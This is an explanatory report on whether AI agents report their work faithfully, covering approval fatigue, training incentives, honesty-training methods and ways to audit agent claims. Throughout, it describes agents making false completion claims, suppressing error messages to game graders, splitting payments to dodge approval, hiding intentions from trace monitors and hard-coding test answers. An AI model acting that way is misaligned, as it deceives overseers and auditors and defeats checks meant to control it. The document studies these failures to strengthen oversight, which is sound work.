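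Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reach a similar view from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a stable preference. If a manager approves twenty payments to a supplier in a row, the firm shouldn't take that as permission to make the twenty-first without asking.

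### Every step or only the risky ones

People disagree about what to do with this evidence. Some want a person to approve every step, so that each action has a named person who could have stopped it. Others argue that reviewers then sign without reviewing, and that a few approvals of risky actions are better evidence.

The most direct test so far gives the first side some support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to participants, including all 7 that overreached. The third group set rules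 in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided what to ask about | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent asked every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

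The group that set its own rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. The last column exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

Participants who received 10 requests were no stricter than those who received 18, which contradicts the simple claim that people review more carefully when an agent asks less often. However, a session of 18 actions is too short to test what happens after 50 or 500, where Anthropic's testers did worst. Approving an overreaching action is not always a mistake. Most participants who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

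Together, the experiments suggest that approving every step can work for a short task, but over a long one, approvals become weak evidence that anyone reviewed the actions. Asking for approval less often helps only if something else reliably stops the dangerous actions that no person sees. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the planted commands, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor that traced where files came from and blocked forbidden actions reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

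Which actions count as risky also matters. A rule applied to each payment separately would never send two payments of €24,100 to the manager for approval. To catch them, the gateway has to total the payments on each invoice, just as the monitor in that test related each request to the agent's earlier steps.

Another option is to ask people to approve plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read the plans, although some rejections may only be requests for a different approach. But an approved plan to "pay this week's invoices" does not show that anyone approved a particular bank account, so large payments would still need their own approval.

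Every firm's approval trail should record whether each approval came from a person, a standing rule or an automated check. If all three appear as "approved", an auditor could credit a manager with reviewing thousands of actions they never saw.

A firm can also test its own reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a false payment request that the gateway will block even if the manager approves it. The share of these requests that the manager refuses would give an auditor some idea of how far to trust the other approvals. Such tests may do little to keep reviewers alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

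## Training and instructing agents to report faithfully

A developer can change how it trains a model, while a firm that rents the model can usually change only the instructions it gives the model. Researchers have tried both methods to make agents' reports and reasons more faithful, with mixed results. Training is also a likely cause of false reports.

### Why training can reward a false report

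In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. A grader that sees only the agent's report can reward a convincing account of work the agent never did.

Suppose an agent has to check 12 invoices, checks 9 and writes its report. A claim that it checked all 12 earns 1 if the grader believes it and −1 if the grader catches it. An admission that three remain earns 0.4. If the grader catches false claims with probability q, a false claim earns on average

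(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

The admission earns more only if 0.4 > 1 − 2q, so q must exceed 30%. The invented detection rates below illustrate how much depends on what the grader reads.

| What the grader reads | False claims caught | Average reward for a false claim | Reward for an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 5% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The report and a small part of the log | 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
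| The report and the full log | 90% | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. Training simply makes the report that scored better over many attempts more frequent.

The agent could also check the last three invoices and truthfully report that it finished. Suppose this earns 0.8 on average, because longer runs sometimes hit a time limit. The false claim still earns more, 0.9, if the grader reads only the report, but finishing the job earns the most if the grader reads the full log. If the developer raised the reward for an admission to 0.9, however, the agent would learn to stop early and say so. The reward for admitting partial work must therefore fall between the reward for a false claim and the higher reward for finishing.

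*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for human graders who see only part of what an agent does. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The agent can let the error message appear in the log or add a few characters to its command to suppress it. A grader who sees no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers the clean log, and the agent learns from training to hide errors.

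Lang and colleagues define how far a grader overestimates a run s as

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Here G is the run's true value and G_obs is the value the grader expects, given what she saw. If a run looks worth 0.9 but is worth 0.4, E⁺ is 0.5. Training on her grades maximises G_obs instead of G. The researchers prove that if the behaviour she rates best is not truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means the agent looks better because the grader overestimates it more. Overjustification means the agent gives up real value to correct a grader who underestimates it, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail. The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the grader.

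The grader in this example read a log, but the agent controlled what appeared in it. More evidence helps the grader only if the agent can't edit it, so a developer should grade from a log that the harness or the operating system writes.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for the overclaims in OverclaimBench. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete, or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. In the second case, training could not have distinguished a model that aims to finish from one that aims to say it has finished, and the difference would appear only on long, tedious jobs. They tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

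### When payment makes a model bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar payoff rule in real training runs. They asked small models whether a short Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program then checked. It could also answer "correct", which always earned a reward without any check, so a model could bluff on a buggy function and still be rewarded.

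Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive if

pr / b > 1

If 70% of the counterexamples are valid and a bluff earns 1, a valid counterexample has to earn more than about 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run above the threshold, the model ended up giving the honest type of answer more than 20% of the time. In runs below it, the model usually ended up at 20% or less, unless it became good enough at honest attempts before bluffs crowded them out.

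Developers can use this by training the skill first. On harder logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, honesty fell to 4–15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 training steps. When the researchers first trained the same model with a generous reward for answers that passed the check, then cut the reward to the same level, honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three runs.

Rewarding honesty too heavily, at a ratio of 3, led two code models to call about half of the correct functions buggy. By analogy, an agent rewarded too heavily for reporting problems may fill its reports with problems that don't exist.

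In one set-up where honesty collapsed, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so training had changed what the model reported without removing the information it needed to report truthfully. These experiments tested a model's verdicts on problems, not its accounts of its own actions, so they support the payoff argument but don't show that it explains overclaiming.

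### What happens when the reward ignores reporting

Many training runs reward success but don't score how a model reports failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how this affects a model that already admits many of its failures. They trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated the training 20 times. The final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs, while the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

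Trivial differences could greatly change the admission rate. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, the rate ranged from 19% to 85%. They also restarted training from a single point saved halfway through, varying only the random choices that followed. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten restarts ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

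A developer who compares two versions of a model only on accuracy could therefore unknowingly replace one that reports most of its failures with one that hides them. A firm has reason to retest its agent's reports after every model update, even if the agent does its work as well as before.

Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In 19 pairs of runs with a larger model, the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. The larger model also solved slightly more puzzles. With the smaller model, however, the penalty reduced performance, by about 8 percentage points on a route-finding task. The method narrowed the spread on both tasks, but it can only preserve honest behaviour the model already has.

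The penalty might also make the model's reasoning traces less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), whom Feng and colleagues cite, report this effect for penalties of this general kind in a preliminary investigation. A developer who uses such a penalty to improve reports of results should therefore also test whether the model's stated reasons are faithful.

### Rewarding admissions and confessions

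A more direct method is to reward the model for reporting failure. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of false completion reports, sets a suitable target by counting an honest report of failure as just as faithful as a true report of success.

After OpenAI found that o3 made false claims, it trained models on infeasible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. They explicitly claimed a full review in 48.4% and did not mention the gap in the other misleading reviews.

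Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so it may have had some effect, but what they learned did not carry over well to long reviews. A plausible reason is that a model trained on impossible tasks learns to report that something stopped it, while nothing stopped the agents in OverclaimBench from opening the remaining files. The training may also work better against invention than against omission. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5, whose system card describes this training, never made up a missing document but often did not mention that a download had failed.

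For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made broader changes, from the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI made these changes together, Astra's better behaviour isn't enough to determine how much the new grading contributed, or whether it made Astra's final reports more accurate.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method called confessions, which separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. The model first gives its main answer and then writes a confession, which a grader scores for honesty alone. Admitting to something in the confession does not lower the model's reward for the task. In the invoice example, an agent that falsely claimed to have checked all 12 invoices could keep its reward of 1 and earn a further reward by confessing.

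That removes the incentive to hide a false claim, but not the incentive to make one. The final report could still be false, so an auditor would need the confession too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the results, noting that confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. It adds that confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. Its own method instead puts honest reporting in an add-on that stays inactive while the model does its task.

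*Split Personality Training* describes self-report fine-tuning, a 2025 method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The trained models also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. This suggests that practice in admitting errors can improve what a model discloses about its reasons. However, answering a question about a goal is easier than reporting accurately on hours of work.

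Fine-tuning the model itself may not be the best way to get such disclosures. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model fine-tuned for honesty and prompted to answer through a marked honest channel scored very slightly below a separately trained observer. The comparison may understate how well fine-tuning works, because the honesty examples came from a different model.

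Direct evidence on agents is weaker. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested honesty training on agents that had an incentive to deceive customers. One model's deception rate was 21% before training and 17–18% after. For one training method, the uncertainty interval ran from 19 percentage points lower to 14 points higher, a range much larger than the improvement. A short run of reinforcement learning also produced no clear change. In one example from the paper, a trained agent issues a refund that it had previously lied to avoid, but the overall rates give little reason to expect this in most cases.

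### Training models to state what influenced them

Researchers have had clearer success training models to state their reasons, though mostly on exam-style questions. In an early method, verbalization fine-tuning, Turpin and colleagues (2025) started with reasoning traces that left out a cue that had changed the answer. They had a language model rewrite the traces to mention the cue, then trained the original model on the rewritten traces.

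Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a test of whether the trace helps a reader predict behaviour. For the version that uses cues, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the trace from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
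3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the prediction succeeds.
4. Training makes the traces that allowed a correct prediction more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The method penalises traces that omit a cue's real influence and traces that claim an influence the cue did not have. Before training, a monitor that read the traces caught 12% of the answers that a cue had changed on a set of logic questions. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the other answers. On a combined score of detection and false alarms, the method gained 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning gained 5.

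The trained model still follows the cues. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, one model first reasoned that it was, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's opinion, and answered no. An invoice agent with this training might still pay on Tuesday because the supplier asked, but it would be more likely to give that reason in its trace.

Hase and Potts found that the improvement held for cues and three sets of questions that the model had not trained on. It mostly did not hold for cues against an answer, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of one. So if an agent avoids a bank account because of a warning in an email, its trace may still omit the warning. The method improved predictions by only about 2 points on more general pairs of related questions, and training on cues did not help with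 those.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt P to the reasoning trace C and from there to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. If the trace is complete in this sense, a reader who knows C learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

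The left side is the information that P still gives about A once C is known. CoT Gradient, the most consistent of their methods, lets only the text of the trace contribute directly to the weight update, so the model learns mainly by writing more useful reasoning rather than by going straight from the prompt to the answer.

They tested this on code repair, where a model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table instead of fixing the program. Models learned to do this with every method, and their code passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces often revealed the table after CoT Gradient but almost never after ordinary training. One of the four new methods, which blocked part of the learning signal in a different way, did not make the cheating visible.

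The effect also appeared outside the training tasks. Jia and colleagues trained a model on ordinary mathematics problems and later gave it wrong hints, which it had never seen in training. It followed them about as often as a conventionally trained model did. In those cases, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint at least implicitly, though fewer stated the hint's influence outright. The conventional model's traces became less revealing during training. The two models were equally accurate without hints.

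Both methods improve the record of why a model gave an answer, but neither study tested whether an agent's final report of its actions became more accurate. The code-repair results are a good reason not to assume that it did. A model could write the table of answers openly in its trace and still tell the user that it had fixed the program.

### The risk of penalising what a trace admits

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model during training for bad intentions that a monitor spots in its reasoning traces can backfire. Davies and Bearman explain that penalising specific content in traces pressures a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

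Suppose the invoice agent receives a reward of 1 for paying an invoice quickly in two halves and 0.6 for asking the manager, who is sometimes slow. The developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a monitor finds an admission such as "Splitting the amount avoids the approval step".

| Behaviour | Trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the manager | Mentions the limit | 0.6 |
| Splits the payment | Admits avoiding the limit | 0 |
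| Splits the payment | Doesn't mention the limit | 1 |

The penalty discourages open evasion, but silent evasion now gets the highest reward. The monitor's alerts would fall to zero, which could look like success, and the auditor would lose the admission that made the split payments easy to judge. To avoid this, the developer can use the monitor to alert people and keep its verdicts out of the reward. Training can still target the behaviour itself, for instance by penalising split payments that appear in the log.

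Later work supports the warning but doesn't rule out all training on traces. Davies and Bearman cite a study by Skaf and colleagues, which found that models can learn to encode their reasoning when training supervises the text, and that this encoding can generalise. Hase and Potts also train on the content of traces, but they penalise a trace for misleading a reader, not for admitting something undesirable. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by basing the reward only on the answer.

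These differences reduce the risk but do not remove it. If the second model in the training by Hase and Potts is easy to fool, the original model could learn phrases that help the second model predict correctly but would mislead a person. More generally, a developer that rewards good-looking traces can no longer treat them as independent evidence, and needs a test that was not used in training.

### Instructions that give failure a place in the report

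A firm that can't retrain its model can still tell it how to report. Sethi and colleagues compared several instructions in the experiments where tools never returned a usable value. The instruction in the original prompt was to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| Instruction | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.10% |
| Original prompt, plus an instruction to check the value | 6.54% |
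| Instruction to check the value in place of the original one | 4.51% |
| Original prompt, plus a required line marked OK or FAILED | 0.87% |

The most effective instruction required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. Of the 688 test cases, 92 improved and one got worse. Sethi and colleagues think it worked because it gave the model an accepted alternative to answering. The other instructions told the model to check the value but not what to do if the check failed. The standard prompts of the nine agent frameworks they examined didn't cover that situation either.

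The line also helped with prompts it was not designed for, though less. The rate of dishonest replies fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's standard prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. Since the tool failed in every test case, these figures don't measure how often the instruction would make a model write FAILED in place of a valid value. A firm should test that before relying on the instruction.

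The status line also helps an auditor because a simple program can read it. More than 99% of the model's replies were honest when it wrote FAILED, but it fabricated a value nearly half the time when it left the line out, so a missing line is a warning. The firm could require the invoice agent to write a status line for each check, such as "delivery note: opened" or "delivery note: not opened", and have software compare it with the log.

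Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit from explicit rules during training. When they trained a model on a polite phrase without specifying when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A required status line would make honest reporting an explicit rule too, but nobody has yet shown that training on one makes agents' reports more reliable.

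Instructions have been less effective at improving stated reasons. Hase and Potts told a model exactly how they would test its traces, which helped, but their best prompt still scored 25 points below training. When Gema and colleagues asked models to explain how each piece of information had shaped an answer, the results varied by model. A model can look at a tool's result to check whether it returned a value, but it may have no such record of what influenced its own choice.

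Even recent models benefit from reporting instructions. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A firm that runs the same models in another harness would have to write and test its own instructions.

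## Checking whether agent-written evidence can be relied on

Neither training nor instructions have made agents' reports accurate enough to accept unchecked. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled, but most of the claims were true. Rejecting these reports outright would lose a lot of good evidence, so an auditor has to work out which claims the records support.

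### Matching a claim to its evidence

The invoice agent's final report reads "Paid €48,200 to the supplier after checking the order and obtaining approval". That sentence contains three claims, about the payment, the check and the approval, and any of them could be false while the others are true. For each claim, the auditor looks for the log entry that would establish it, then tests whether the entry matches the claim's object, conditions and state.

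For the check, the log shows that the agent fetched a purchase order at 13:41. The object matches if this is the order for this invoice, not another from the same supplier. The conditions match if the agent saw the whole order, since a call that returned only the first page can't support a claim to have checked all of it. The state matches if the order was still current when the agent paid at 14:05. If the purchasing department had cut the order to €42,800 at 13:50, the agent would have checked an outdated version.

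Yang and colleagues, who set out these three tests, describe real failures of each. A user wanted an error message to appear on a model's card, but the agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that it had changed the card. Another agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third pushed a fix and reported it "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on an older version. A checker that looked only for a related action would have passed all three claims.

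The evidence needed depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I opened the purchase order" | A log entry for that order, with the contents returned | An entry for another order, or a failed call |
| Outcome | "The supplier received €48,200" | Confirmation from the supplier or its bank | The agent's request to pay |
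| Non-action | "I made no other payments" | A complete record of every route by which the agent could pay | A log with no other payments but possible gaps |
| Reason | "I paid on Tuesday because of the due date" | Reruns in which changing the due date changes the payment date | The agent's rationale or reasoning trace |
| Approval | "The manager approved this payment" | An earlier entry from the manager's own login for the exact amount and account | An approver field that the agent filled in |

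Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified 20,641 claims in coding agents' reports. In 62.7% of them the agent claimed to have done something, in 32.0% it claimed an outcome, and in 5.3% it claimed not to have done something. Claims about actions are the easiest to check. One agent reported that it had posted a comment on a pull request, and its log contained the command that posted it. Another reported creating pull request 117, but its log showed only commands that inspected an earlier test run and read some files.

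An outcome claim needs a later log entry showing that someone or something verified the result, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest having software flag outcome claims that lack one. They reverse their matching rule for claims that the agent did not do something, so "I did not modify the config" counts as supported if no log entry refers to that file. This is reasonable for a first pass, but it can miss changes made by a script whose command never names the file.

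Some claims can't be shown to be true or false. Yang and colleagues left 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. They also did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had run a test. A checker limited to "true" and "false" would have to guess in such cases, so an auditor should want one that can also return "unresolved".

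### Two automatic checkers with very different results

Checking every claim by hand would take up much of the time that the agent saved. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to read a report and the record of the work that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the record, and labels each faithful or unfaithful, with its evidence. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of error they had found earlier, such as overstated success. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

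On 2,356 claims that people had already labelled, FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The baseline scored 80.42%. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged as unfaithful really were (its precision).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with a model they call an adjudicator, which judged claims that their matching rules could not place. To test it, they hand-coded 99 of these claims without looking at its verdicts. The adjudicator agreed with the hand coding on 55 of them, or 56%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's κ removes:

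κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses "supported". The adjudicator labeled 66 of the 99 claims "supported" and the human coder labeled 36, so p_e is 45% and κ is 0.185, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The counts and κ scores for FaithDetector and its baseline in this table follow from their published percentages.

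| Checker | Unfaithful or unsupported claims caught | False alarms on other claims | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 0.86 |
| Same model, one simple question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 0.61 |
| Adjudicator | 26 of 63 (41%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 0.19 |

The adjudicator's mistakes mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the human coder found unsupported and rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. An auditor who relied on it would have overestimated the agent's honesty.

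Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The adjudicator judged only the claims that simple rules had failed to match, which are probably harder than average. It received a set of candidate actions from the session, while FaithDetector could search the full record. FaithDetector's instructions also listed specific ways real work can fall short of a claim. The baseline's lower score suggests that careful instructions help, though the baseline differed from FaithDetector in other ways too. The models may also have differed in ability, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't name the one they used as adjudicator. Nobody has run both checkers on the same claims, so we don't know how much each difference mattered.

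FaithDetector's score also somewhat overstates how well it would perform in real use, because the test excluded claims that the human annotators could not resolve, and in practice it would have to label those too. Some of its errors come from its standard of proof being too strict. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. An auditor of payments might prefer that stricter standard.

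A firm shouldn't assume that either result applies to its own agent. It can use the method that exposed the adjudicator's weakness, by having someone label about a hundred claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and then comparing the labels with the verdicts.

### Graphs that lead from a claim to its evidence

A verdict is easier to trust if a person can see the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a record of an agent's session into a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work backwards. Typed links show that a step *uses* or *produces* a file, that a result is *checked_by* a test, and that a piece of evidence *supports* a claim. For the invoice, a reviewer would start at "Paid after checking the order" and follow the links to the comparison of the two documents, then to the documents themselves.

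In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing points, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. Its final status showed one passing run, but the graph recorded which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer needs this information to check whether a claim's conditions match its evidence.

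The graph's bottom layer deserves more trust than the layers above it, because ordinary code copies its messages, tool calls and results from the session. A model groups these into steps and draws the links, so a *supports* link is a model's judgment that one thing supports another. Kim and colleagues call the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth" and keep the original records one click away. They demonstrated it on two sessions but did not measure how often its links are right or whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. The adjudicator did badly at deciding whether an action supports a claim, which is a reason to want that measurement.

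### False alarms when false claims are rare

FaithDetector's precision of 91% depends on how common unfaithful claims are. In its test they made up about a fifth of all claims. If u is the share of claims that are unfaithful, and the checker catches 86.98% of them and wrongly flags 2.24% of the others, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.8698u / [0.8698u + 0.0224(1 − u)]

The table shows what this means for 10,000 claims.

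| Unfaithful claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,740 | 260 | 179 | 91% |
| 500 (5%) | 435 | 65 | 213 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 87 | 13 | 222 | 28% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 1 | 224 | 4% |

The checker is equally good in every row. As unfaithful claims become rarer, it has fewer to catch but raises about as many false alarms, so an alarm is less likely to be correct when the agent reports more faithfully.

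A checker can save a lot of work even if only 28% of the claims it flags are unfaithful. If 1% of 10,000 claims are unfaithful, a person would review 309 flagged claims instead of all 10,000 and would find 87 of the 100 unfaithful ones. But a firm that automatically rejected flagged reports, or penalised the agent for them in training, would mostly be acting on accurate claims. The calculation assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same. If an agent stops making crude false claims and makes only subtle ones, recall will probably fall.

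### How many claims to sample

To estimate how often its agent's claims are false, a firm can check a random sample of them thoroughly. If a share p of all claims are false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59 for p = 5%, 299 for p = 1%, and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if all n sampled items are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would come out clean no more than one time in twenty.

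Finding an error weakens the bound. With one false claim among 59, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 7.8%. To tolerate one error and keep the 5% bound, she would have to plan for 93 items from the start. She can't legitimately keep drawing new samples until one comes out clean.

The calculation assumes that whoever checks the sample notices every false claim. If FaithDetector screens the sample first and a person correctly judges the claims it flags, each false claim has an 87% chance of being caught. The condition becomes (1 − 0.87p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which raises the two sample sizes from 59 to 68 and from 299 to 343.

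The auditor also has to draw the claims from many reports, because false claims cluster, as they did in the reports that Yang and colleagues examined. An auditor who checked fifty-nine claims from two long reports would learn a lot about those reports but little about the agent. A low error rate also doesn't rule out an expensive error, because the formula counts a false claim about a €30 refund the same as one about a €48,200 payment. A firm can deal with this by checking every large payment and sampling the rest.

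### When a clean sample proves little

A sample represents only the list it came from. If the invoice agent made 1,000 payments and the log has 950 of them, the auditor can't select the other 50, however many items she draws. She therefore has to check the log against the bank statements before she samples from it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger check that failed in this way. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three break-ins to real systems. The AI-assisted search behind the scan had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found that they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Sampling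 from the original 141,000 could not have revealed this break-in because the missing transcripts were not among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, although Claude would not have reviewed a transcript that had none of the signs the scan looked for.

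Sampling also fails if the agent can tell which items the auditors will check. Suppose the firm always audits payments above €10,000. An agent that carefully checks delivery notes for those payments but makes up the checks for smaller ones would pass every audit. Training that penalises only the errors auditors find could produce this behaviour without the agent planning it. The firm should choose the sample at random after the agent has filed its report, and keep the selection rule out of anything the agent can read.

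### Redoing the work

The auditor can also repeat part of the agent's work and compare the results, which auditors call reperformance. It works best when the person or program repeating the work starts from the original documents and hasn't seen the agent's answer, since a reviewer who knows the agent found a match is more likely to find one too.

Repeating the work tests whether the result was right, but it can't show that the agent did what it reported. Suppose an agent approves an invoice and reports that it checked the delivery note. A clerk then opens the note and finds that the goods match the invoice. The payment was proper, but the agent may never have opened the note. If it didn't, next month it could approve an invoice for goods that never arrived. The auditor needs the log to find out whether the agent opened the note.

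The documents also have to be in the same state as when the agent used them. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original working environments from their transcripts, so they accepted a later check only if they could tie it to the same object, conditions and state as the claim. A firm that wants to repeat an agent's work has to save the versions of the files the agent saw. It can't safely repeat the payment, but it can use a test copy of its systems to repeat the checks that came before the payment.

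### Planting errors with known answers

An auditor may not know which errors a sample of ordinary work contains, so it helps to test the agent on planted ones. A firm could put 20 invoices that don't match their delivery notes into a test batch and count how many the agent reports. If it reports all 20, the sampling formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on its miss rate for errors like those planted. If it misses some, the log helps to show whether it never opened the delivery note or opened it and overlooked the mismatch. The batch should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

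The planted defects need testing too. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed every file and line an agent would need to recognise each defect in OverclaimBench. They confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, that it no longer did once they removed the defect, and that every listed file was necessary. Without these checks, a missed defect might only mean that the defect was impossible to find.

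A similar method can test the checkers. Yang and colleagues propose writing three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges so heavily that it hides real progress. An agent that updated six places in an app and missed a seventh should report exactly that. If it simply dropped the claim that it had updated all seven, its report would no longer be false, but it would omit the six updates the agent completed. A checker that only counts false claims would reward that vagueness, and agents trained against it could learn to report as little as possible.

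### Keeping the checker independent

If a model checks the work of another copy of itself, both may make the same mistake or favour similar writing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list this as a limitation of their study, because the model that extracted claims came from the same family as most of the agents. They planned a comparison with an unrelated model but did not run it.

Using a checker from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can be misled by the same confident closing sentence. If a second checker had the same error rates as FaithDetector but made its errors independently, re-examining the 309 alarms in the 1% case would leave about 76 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 94% of the remaining alarms would be right. But if the second checker also required direct proof that a file exists, it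 would repeat the first one's false alarm about the installation command.

When a model checks an agent's report, independent evidence probably matters more than which model does the checking. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 4.8 judged reports by other Claude models, but a program had already established which files those models had opened. For the invoice agent, ordinary code should likewise compare amounts, account numbers and times, and a model should judge only the wording.

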